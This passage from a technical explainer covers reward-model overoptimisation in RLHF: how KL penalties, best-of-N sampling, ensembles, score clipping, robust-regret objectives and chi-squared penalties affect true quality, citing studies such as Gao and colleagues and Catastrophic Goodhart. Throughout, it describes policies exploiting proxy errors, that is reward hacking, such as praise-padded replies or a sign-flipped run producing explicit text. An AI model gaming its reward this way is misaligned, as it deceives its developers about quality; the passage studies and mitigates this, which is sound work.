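
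## How true quality changes as the model moves from its reference

As a policy moves away from its reference, people usually find its replies better at first, then worse if it moves too far. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed this with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used PPO to train several policies to summarise Reddit posts, varying the KL coefficient but keeping the same reward model, which they had trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

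Three of the policies trained against this reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and finished at these distances from the SFT model:

| KL coefficient | Final KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving the coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the KL by five, close to the factor of four that the Gaussian formula predicts.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually people liked higher-scoring summaries less. A policy 250 nats from the reference wrote long, poor and oddly worded summaries, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

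A policy can exploit small errors in a reward model. On posts that told embarrassing stories without asking for advice, a later 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred, 66% of the time, a human summary with "What should I do?" added at the end over the original summary.

A policy can move quite far before the reward model's errors outweigh the gains. Stiennon and colleagues' final 1.3-billion-parameter policy was 18 nats from the SFT model, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. Their 6.7-billion-parameter policy was 14 nats away, and the matching reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of comparisons between that policy's summaries, down from 70% for the SFT model's. But labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the comparisons had probably just become harder.

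### The curve measured with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues measured these curves in more detail with the setup described earlier, in which a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model replaces the human judges. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and they used a KL penalty in only one set of PPO experiments.

They also tested best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies from the unchanged reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The table shows the results for one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

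| Replies sampled | Reply kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored three wrong answers above the right one. The gold model also wrongly scored the pothole slightly above the sponge. Gold reward in this study therefore means agreement with a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since the experiments leave out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

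Scores for a single question jump around, but averages over many questions form smooth curves. Gao and colleagues describe these curves in terms of *d* = √KL, because KL grows roughly with the square of the distance between two policies. For PPO, the gain in gold reward over the initial policy is

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

where α_RL and β_RL are constants fitted to the measurements. This β_RL has nothing to do with the KL coefficient β, which was zero in these runs. The gain is in standard deviations of the gold score.

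To find the peak, set the derivative α_RL − β_RL log *d* − β_RL to zero. This gives

$$\log d^*=\frac{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}}{\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}}-1,\qquad R(d^*)=\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d^*$$

Suppose α_RL = 0.6 and β_RL = 0.25 (invented values). Then log *d*\* = 1.4, so *d*\* = 4.06 and the peak is at 16.4 nats.

| KL (nats) | *d* | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 0.92 |
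| 16.4 | 4.06 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 0.78 |
| 121.5 | 11.02 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.14 | −0.88 |

In this example, a run that stops at 6 nats gets 91% of the best possible gain, while one that reaches 200 nats ends up worse than the SFT model.

The shape around the peak is the same for any positive constants. If *u* is the distance *d* divided by *d*\*, the gain is *u*(1 − log *u*) times the peak gain. Stopping at half the peak's KL loses 5% of the peak gain, and going to twice the peak's KL loses 8%. The loss is 15% at a quarter of the peak's KL and 39% at four times the peak's KL. The entire gain is gone at about 7.4 (*e*²) times the peak's KL. Stopping too early is therefore safer than stopping too late when the peak's location is uncertain.

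The formula cannot be right very close to the reference, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives that avoid the infinite slope, but these fitted or extrapolated less well, or needed an extra constant. For best-of-N, the fitted curve is *d*(α − β*d*), with its own constants. They chose this form using results for up to 1,000 replies, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000 replies, about 10 nats.

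The rise and fall also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fits the PPO formula to DPO and two similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The formula fits much better than a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in *d* fits about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithm.

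### Reward-model size, data and policy size

A policy can be optimised further against a larger reward model before true quality starts to fall. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could keep α_RL the same for proxies of every size, while β_RL fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak's position depends on β_RL through an exponential, so a small change in β_RL can move it a long way. In the invented example, lowering β_RL from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 to 55 nats and raises the best gain from 1.01 to 1.48.

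More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues warn that other internal results disagreed, so this finding may be specific to their setup.

Training on four times as much data improved the gold reward, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not. The losses on held-out comparisons follow a similar pattern. Always predicting even odds would give a loss of 0.693.

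| Training data | Passes | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

The middle and bottom rows use the same number of training steps, but the extra passes produced only 7% of the improvement that the extra data did. These results come from just above the threshold, so a second pass could still help a project with far more data.

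Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy, and again against a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither is near the lower end of the range for small chat models.

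The study of DPO and similar methods found a much stronger effect of model size. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reached higher KL than larger ones under the same settings and got worse almost immediately, while a 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation. In these methods, the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model. That could explain the difference from PPO, where the two sizes can vary separately.

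### Why random errors alone do not make quality fall

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues use a classification of several ways this can happen. In the mildest, regressional Goodhart, the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent random noise, so selecting replies with high proxy scores partly selects for noise that happened to raise the score.

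Let *X* be the gold reward, with mean μ, and let *Z* be noise with mean zero. If both are Gaussian, the expected gold reward of a reply with proxy score *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is 1/1.5, or two thirds. A policy that chooses replies only by their proxy score and raises that score by 3 points therefore gains 2 points of gold reward. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

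The measured curves do fall, so something else must be happening. Gao and colleagues mainly blame replies unlike those in the reward model's training data, a problem called extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may go on rewarding length long after extra words have stopped helping. (Errors with heavy tails, which a later section covers, can also break the formula.)

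"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the two effects to the two fitted constants. Random noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward from the start, which lowers α_RL. Unfamiliar replies cause the later decline, which β_RL describes. This fits the finding that larger reward models have a lower β_RL, since they should score unfamiliar replies more accurately.

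The formula also suggests why new comparisons from the current policy might help. Suppose we divide the distance *d* into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model before each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the formula predicts an extra gain of β_RL *d* log *k*. In the invented example, four stages would raise the gain at *d* = 4.06 from 1.01 to 2.42. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large *k*, because each stage becomes very short and the formula breaks down over very short distances.

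### Whether a KL penalty does more than early stopping

In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with a larger penalty settled at a lower KL, but the gold reward at any given KL was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on true quality as stopping an unpenalised run early.

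At a given KL, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised runs. Theory predicts this, because the penalised objective favours the changes that raise proxy reward most per nat of KL. The gold reward didn't rise too, so the extra proxy reward was all error. Anyone judging these runs by proxy reward would have wrongly concluded that the penalty had improved the policy.

Policies with equal gold reward can still behave differently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that penalised training reaches a higher proxy reward, so it must produce a different policy. It also describes stopping at a KL threshold as an implicit form of KL regularisation. On that reading, the experiment compares two ways of limiting KL and gives no reason to train without a limit.

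Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO already limits each update, which indirectly slows the growth of KL from the initial policy. They could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty. Lambert contradicts their result, stating that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL, but cites no measurement.

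A later test suggests that a penalty can do more than early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, with early stopping in every run. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for the reward models and judged the final replies against reference answers.

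| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

The penalty raised the win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points. This suggests it did more than stop training early, because otherwise the unpenalised runs should have done as well at their own stopping points. However, the penalty strength was tuned at each size, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well, and the comparison doesn't show quality at equal KL. The training method also differs from PPO in taking a single step per batch, which makes PPO's clip unnecessary and may make an explicit penalty more important.

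Ackermann and colleagues also got more gold reward at the same KL by using reference resets, which replace the frozen reference with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals. In their summarisation experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a higher gold score at a given KL from the original model than with any fixed coefficient they tried. Its win rate against reference summaries was 78.1%, compared with 62.2% under the ordinary penalty.

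In theory, resets should have the same effect as a lower coefficient. Multiplying by exp(*r*/β) in each of *i* rounds is the same as multiplying once by exp(*ir*/β), so the optimum is the one for a coefficient of β/*i*. In practice, lowering the coefficient did not match the resets, so the route a policy takes during training affects its quality. Resets improved the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by 16 percentage points, but the 1.5-billion-parameter one did no better with them (82.0% against 82.5%). Resets also need many more training steps.

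Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried several KL coefficients on a Pythia model of the same size. Larger coefficients held the policy at a lower KL but limited exploration. The highest gold reward came at a moderate KL, from a method that gives less weight to a reply if a small change in the reward model would reverse the direction of that reply's update. The researchers argue that a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not the direction.

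Gao and colleagues' result holds for changes to the penalty in one PPO setup. It doesn't mean that KL alone determines quality. It is also little help in predicting whether a run will reach the best stopping point, and earlier sections described policies that collapsed without a large enough penalty.

### PPO spends more KL than best-of-N

We can calculate the KL of best-of-N sampling without measuring it. Rank all possible replies by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that ties are negligible. A reply at rank *u* is the best of N with a density of N*u*^(N−1), while the reference has a density of 1 everywhere. Averaging the log of this ratio over the replies kept gives

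$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}N}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence from the reference model of 1.2 nats for 8 replies, 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512. If scores are Gaussian, the best of 512 replies is on average 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. No policy with the same KL can gain more than 3.24 standard deviations, so best-of-512 achieves about 94% of the maximum possible gain.

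Real reward scores are not Gaussian, but the limit has an exact form for any scores. The earlier formula for the reward in terms of the best policy makes it easy to derive. Averaging that formula over the best policy's replies, then over the reference's, and subtracting gives

$$\text{gain}=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]$$

In the three-reply moon example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.28 and 0.20 nats, and their sum matches the rise in proxy score from 0.38 to 0.87.

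Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove this result and show how to estimate the limit from the reference model's replies alone. They compared the limit with training results on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N came close to the limit on both tasks, while PPO, GRPO and DPO all gave substantially less reward for the same KL.

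Part of the reason is that the two methods search differently. Best-of-N only chooses among replies the reference writes, and its KL grows with the logarithm of N. PPO repeatedly changes the weights, each time starting from the last policy. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of PPO's updates change the wording without changing the reward, but still add KL.

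Other reinforcement-learning algorithms may gain about as much reward as PPO at a given KL. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with another algorithm on summarisation and dialogue at a range of KL coefficients. Their reward-model scores were very similar at each KL, and most of the differences looked like noise.

Moving further from the reference does not in itself make PPO's replies worse. Stiennon and colleagues found that human judges rated PPO and best-of-N policies with the same average proxy reward as similar in quality, although the PPO policies were further from the reference. Gao and colleagues also found the two methods more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher than best-of-N's.

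A small project can use this similarity to test a reward model before running PPO. For each prompt, it can sample replies from the SFT model, pick the best of 8, 64 or 512 by proxy score, and have an independent judge compare the quality of the selected replies. If quality starts to fall at some average proxy score, it is likely to start falling at a similar score under PPO, though probably at a much higher KL. The test cannot reveal problems with replies that the SFT model almost never writes.

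### How much KL a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of comparison data. Researchers at MIT proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL budget, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. With a small KL budget, the policy cannot move far enough from its reference to use everything the reward model has learned. A large budget removes that limit, but the gain is then limited by how much useful information the comparisons contain.

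The theory treats the gold rewards of possible replies as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. It proves an upper limit of

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with *K* is the square-root limit from the Gaussian case. The other term follows from counting. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different replies, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. Even a perfect ranking of those replies can only identify the best of them, and the expected maximum of *n* Gaussian draws is at most σ√(2 log *n*) above the mean.

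To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew replies from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 replies, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. They also used the reweighting method described earlier to imitate an ideal policy trained with a KL penalty.

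The table shows how well four formulas fitted the peak gains for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with best-of-N and noise-free labels. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Gain grows in line with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log *M*) | 0.992 |
| log *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

For this proxy, the data do not show whether √(log *M*) or log *M* fits better. For the two larger proxies, with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured the square root. Random errors that reversed 33.6% of the preference labels made the fits slightly worse but did not change the general pattern. The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

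The researchers recommend a KL budget that grows in line with log(*pM*). Nobody knows *p* for a real project, so the rule cannot give the budget itself. It does give the change in budget when the amount of data changes, because *p* cancels. Going from 5,000 comparisons, the number Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks, to the 60,000 they used for summaries adds

$$\log 60{,}000-\log 5{,}000=\log 12\approx 2.5\ \text{nats}$$

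Twelve times as much labelling therefore justifies only about 2.5 more nats, and perhaps less, because the gain the researchers prove achievable depends on log(*p*√(2*M*)), which rises by only about 1.2 nats.

The experiments support this budget rule less directly than they support the formula for the gain. The fits describe how high the gold reward peaks, but they don't test whether the KL at the peak grows with log *M*. The search ended at 8 nats, so it would have missed any later peak. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Their smallest dataset covered two prompts, so some of the improvement probably came from a greater variety of prompts. A project that collects more comparisons for the same prompts might gain less.

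The theory also predicts that gold reward will level off, but in practice it often falls. In calculating the achievable gain, the theory assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy harder cannot lower the expected gold reward. A trained reward model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar replies, so exceeding the budget can lower the gold reward.

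The researchers leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work. Until someone runs those tests, the rule's value in nats, log(*pM*), should not serve as a PPO setting, because PPO uses more KL for the same gain. For example, Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward models on about 65,000 comparisons, so log(*pM*) would be at most 11.1 nats, even if every reply were relevant to every prompt. Yet labellers still preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy's summaries to the human ones after the policy had moved 18 nats from its reference.

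## Reward errors that a KL limit misses, and what else is tried

KL divergence is an average over replies, so it can stay low while a policy occasionally writes something the reference almost never would. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference 99% of the time. It spends the other 1% on replies that the reference produces with a total probability of e^−100. Its divergence is

$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{e^{-100}}+0.99\,\log 0.99\approx 0.954-0.010=0.944\ \text{nats}$$

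If the proxy scores those replies at 1,000 and ordinary replies average zero, the mean score rises by 10, while the KL penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.09.

A reply with a probability of e^−100, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, can still be coherent. A 100-token reply is that unlikely if the reference model gives each of its tokens a probability of 37%.

An adaptive controller would make the problem worse. About 72% of batches of 32 replies contain no exploit, and a batch's average KL exceeds 6 nats only when it contains at least three. A controller with a target of 6 would therefore lower β after more than 99% of updates. Logging the largest log-ratio and the largest score in each batch would reveal the exploits, because each has a log-ratio of about 95 nats.

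The example leaves out how PPO would find such replies. PPO can reinforce only what it samples, so it would have to reach them through intermediate replies with rising scores. A score of 1,000 is also extreme for a reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of about 1. At a score of 5, the exploit would add 0.05 to the mean, which is less than the penalty. Whether a rare exploit raises the objective depends on how quickly scores can grow as replies become rarer.

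### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem about heavy-tailed distributions. A distribution of scores *r* has a heavy upper tail if the chance of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{s\to\infty}e^{as}\,P(r>s)=\infty\quad\text{for every }a>0$$

If the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any score *M* and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean score above *M* and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

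The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold *t* and raise the chance of a score above *t* to *c*/*t*, keeping everything else in proportion. The mean score rises by at least about *c*, and the divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,P(r>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, −log *P*(*r* > *t*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as *t* increases. The table illustrates this with *c* = 10. An output from the reference scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³ in the power-law column and e^(−*t*) in the exponential column.

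| Threshold *t* | Replies above it under the new policy | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

In every row, the mean score rises by about 10 or more. As exploits become rarer and more extreme, the KL divergence needed for this rise falls with the power-law tail but stays near 10 nats with the exponential tail, which counts as light.

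The theorem applies to language models because adding a token to a text has a deterministic result and the score depends only on the finished text. Concluding that the extra score is worthless also requires the true reward to have a light tail, so that a policy with almost no divergence from the reference must have almost the same true reward. Neither step assumes that the proxy's errors are independent of true quality.

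The closed-form optimum also fails for heavy-tailed scores, because the total *Z*, an average of exp(*r*/β) over the reference's replies, is then infinite at every β. A model with a length limit has finitely many replies, so its scores do have a maximum, but the theorem still matters in practice if the scores follow a heavy tail up to very large values.

The result proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty would more likely drive up both reward and KL, which could still improve true quality. They are more worried about a KL cap or an adaptive target like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. More extreme exploits increase KL, so a policy at its limit has to reduce KL elsewhere, either by exploiting less often or by giving up real improvements. Once exploits supply most of the score, giving up real improvements lowers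 the score less.

For independent errors with light tails, they prove the opposite. If true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero. The same is true of the jointly Gaussian case described earlier, in which a positively correlated proxy keeps helping.

Filtering replies by proxy score has the same weakness. Suppose we keep only replies that score above a threshold. If the reward errors are independent and heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually returns average true quality to its level before filtering, because the highest scores come almost entirely from single huge errors.

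### What tests of real reward models found

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of one outlier, but were still consistent with a light tail.

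A sample of 16,000 texts cannot represent replies much rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and a mean score 0.026 points higher. By the Gaussian formula, the best policy at that divergence would raise the mean score by 5.2 standard deviations.

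This is fairly good evidence that these two models had no extreme exploits at low KL divergence. It does not rule them out, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Heavy-tailed errors would also be hard to detect if they cancelled heavy-tailed true rewards, though the researchers consider this unlikely.

A proxy with light-tailed errors can still be unsafe to optimise. The true quality of real policies does fall under optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because errors depend on quality. One of their examples shows that this dependence matters even when the errors are unbiased. True quality is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to replies within one standard deviation of average quality, and none to the rest. The highest scores then come from middling replies with noisy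 scores. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the selected replies approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the noisy band a better reply is still more likely to pass a high threshold.) Quality falls only if the overrated replies are worse than the ones they displace, as reply D is in the moon example.

### Fluent text with the wrong goal

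A KL penalty can also work as intended while the policy learns to write text that people rate very low. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while changing their code. This would normally produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while it aimed for the lowest-rated text. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent.

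The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training finished. They later suggested letting any labeller stop a run.

The average KL would not have revealed the mistake. With Gaussian scores, the best policy for a reversed reward is σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference, the same distance as the best policy for the correct reward. The penalty helps keep replies fluent because the reference is fluent, but it discourages harmful replies only to the extent that they are rare under the reference, and a large enough reward relative to β can still outweigh it.

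### Combining several reward models

Collecting new comparisons of the policy's current replies can directly correct a reward model's mistakes. Other methods make better use of existing comparisons. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

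An invented set of scores shows the three ways they combined the models.

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short and clear | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D, empty praise | 4, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.9 |

The mean still favours D, because one low score cannot offset four that are too high. The other two rules favour A. If all five models had overrated D by the same amount, none of the rules would have helped.

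Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between labellers. With best-of-N sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the proxies' scores still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

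PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation required β = 0.2, 20 times the value used with the ensemble, and this stronger penalty significantly lowered the final gold score.

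At 16 bits per parameter, five 44-million-parameter models take up 0.44 GB, but five 1.3-billion-parameter models take up 13 GB. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less memory, a single reward model with three output layers. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and proxy, it reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models, and both did better than standard PPO. The shared model also needed only one pass over the data, while each separate model needed three. But sharing most of the network probably makes the three outputs' mistakes more alike, so disagreement between them may be a weaker sign of reward errors.

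### Limiting the scores

Clipping the scores removes extreme rewards directly, but a given clipping range protects against exploits only down to a certain β. Suppose the code in the low-KL example clips every score at 5. At β = 0.1, the formula for π* gives the exploit odds of e^(50−100) = e^−50 against ordinary replies with a score of zero, so the policy almost never uses it. At β = 0.05, the odds are e^(100−100) = 1, and the policy uses the exploit half the time.

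A smoother option passes each score through the sigmoid function, which shrinks differences between high scores. In the three-reply moon example, scores of 0, 1 and 3 for B, A and D become 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95. If we lower β to 0.23, which keeps the preference for A over B as strong as it was at β = 1, reply D's probability is 4% instead of 11%, and the true score is 0.53 instead of 0.42. But D still has the highest score, so a low enough β would make the policy favour it.

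A cap on the reward score has to apply to each reply. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average score instead can make things worse. Once the average is near the cap, the policy can gain little except by lowering its KL, and rare, extreme exploits keep the average high while adding almost no KL.

Clipping also discards information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose true reward has heavy tails. If its rewards are clipped, all losses beyond the limit get the same reward, so the agent isn't trained to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. For a chat model, the equivalent might be a rare reply that does serious harm. A small project can count the scores it clips in each batch and read some of the replies that received them.

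### Hedging against regret

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that KL regularisation is only a "last-resort hedge". It restricts how far the policy can move, but the policy still maximises the same faulty score within that range, so they prefer to change the score.

Their method considers every set of rewards within a total distance δ of the proxy's scores. A standard robust method would choose the policy with the best worst-case reward. Wang and colleagues choose the one with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall compared with the best policy for the same set of rewards. For one prompt, with *r_i* the proxy score of reply *i* and π_*i* its probability, the worst-case regret is

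$$\delta+\max_i\,(r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i r_i$$

The middle term is large when a high-scoring reply has little probability, so the best policy divides probability among the leading replies. It always picks the top reply when δ is tiny, and approaches equal probabilities for all replies as δ grows.

In the three-reply moon example, the proxy's total error is 4 points, all on D. With δ = 4, the method gives D a probability of 75% and A 25%, for a true score of −0.5. That is better than always choosing D, which would score −1, but worse than the untrained reference, which scores 0.34. The formula contains no reference policy, so the result doesn't depend on how rarely the reference writes D. In actual training, the policy starts from the reference and learns from its own samples, so D's rarity gives some protection.

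The training method adds a bonus to GRPO's rewards for sampled replies with high proxy scores and low probability. It also increases δ as KL grows, based on an inequality that holds for any λ above zero. With *h* as the size of the proxy's error on a reply,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

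In the low-KL example, if the exploit's true reward is zero, the average error is 10. At λ = 0.1, the log term is ln 2 and the bound is 16. If the errors have heavy tails, the log term is infinite for every λ, so the inequality doesn't limit the average error even when the KL is small. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. A separate reward model supplied the gold score, and the proxy agreed with it on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method's highest average gold score over five seeds, as a gain over the starting policy.

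| Method | Highest gold gain | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, mean minus disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Robust regret | 1.43 | 32 |

Robust regret beat GRPO by 13%. But none of the runs used an explicit KL penalty, so the results do not show whether robust regret beats a well-tuned KL penalty. Tuning the method's budget and other settings also relied partly on the gold model, so it requires a better judge than the proxy from the start. All the methods could still get worse after the policy moved too far from its starting point.

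The ensembles' poor results don't necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, because the two studies compared methods at different points in training. Coste and colleagues compared gold scores after a fixed amount of training, by which time a policy trained against a single reward model was often past its best point. Wang and colleagues compared each method at its best point. Ensembles may do more to prevent a decline than to raise the peak, which would make them most useful to a project that cannot tell when to stop training.

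### Chi-squared penalties

Another approach keeps the proxy but replaces KL with a measure that reacts more strongly to rare replies. The chi-squared divergence is the average probability ratio, minus one:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1$$

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a huge ratio on 1% of replies adds little to it. In the low-KL example, KL is 0.944 nats, but chi-squared is 0.01² × e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10³⁹. With the power-law tail from the earlier table, raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 lowers KL from 1.06 to 0.02 nats but raises chi-squared from about 10,000 to a million.

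The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a matching guarantee. If the proxy's errors have standard deviation *s* on the reference's replies, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{error}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\text{error}]\big|\le s\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

This requires only that the errors have finite variance, which many heavy-tailed distributions have. A project with a better judge can also estimate *s* from a sample of the reference's replies, but the sample can miss rare errors.

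With a penalty of β/2 times chi-squared, the best policy for a prompt is

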